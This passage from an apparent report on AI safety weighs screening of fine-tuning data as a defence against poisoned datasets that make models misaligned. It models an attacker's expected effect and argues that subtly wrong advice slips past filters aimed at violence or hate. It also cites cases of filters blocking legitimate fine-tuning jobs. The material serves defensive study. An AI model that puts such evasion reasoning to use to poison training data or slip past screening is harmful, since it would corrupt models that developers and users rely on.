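The argument for content screening is that it makes attacks harder. Openly harmful data is easy to produce and can work with a few hundred examples. Blocking it leaves attackers with methods that may need more data, knowledge of the model or an elaborate search. Screening also catches harmful data that people include by mistake.

How much this achieves depends on the frontier, and the invented datasets from the start of the report show why. Suppose an attacker gets one attempt, and detected data does no damage. The expected effect of a dataset is then its potency multiplied by its chance of going undetected:

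expected effect = P(X) × (1 − det(X))

Without screening, the attacker would use dataset D and raise misalignment by 35 points. With screening, D gets through only 20% of the time, so its expected effect falls to 7 points. If only datasets A to D exist, the attacker's best choice is then C, with an expected effect of 10 points, so screening prevents most of the damage. If the attacker also has dataset E, which is almost as potent as D but goes undetected 90% of the time, the expected effect is 30.6 points and screening prevents little of the damage.

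Subtly wrong advice looks much more like E than A to a filter that looks for violence or hate. A language model can write subtly wrong advice as well as it can write obviously wrong advice, so the subtlety probably takes little extra effort. The argument that stealth makes an attack harder is stronger for data with no readable harmful content, especially when the attacker doesn't know the model.

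Screening also burdens honest users. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes how Microsoft's scan blocked an organization from training a classifier because the data included violent examples, which the classifier needed. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that the company rejected a clean training file as unsafe without explaining why. These complaints don't show how common false alarms are, but they do show that a stricter filter would make legitimate fine-tuning harder.

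Critics of screening can also argue that it gives false assurance. A company may assume a file is safe because it passed the filter, and then test the fine-tuned model less thoroughly. Even an accurate filter would then do harm, because passing a check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm is almost no evidence that a file won't make the model dishonest or broadly misaligned.

Screening for openly harmful data is probably still worth the little computing it takes, as long as it doesn't replace testing the finished model. OpenAI tells customers to run their own safety evaluations even if a model passes OpenAI's checks. For a model fine-tuned on medical advice, those evaluations should include medical questions as well as unrelated ones, and someone who knows medicine should read the answers.
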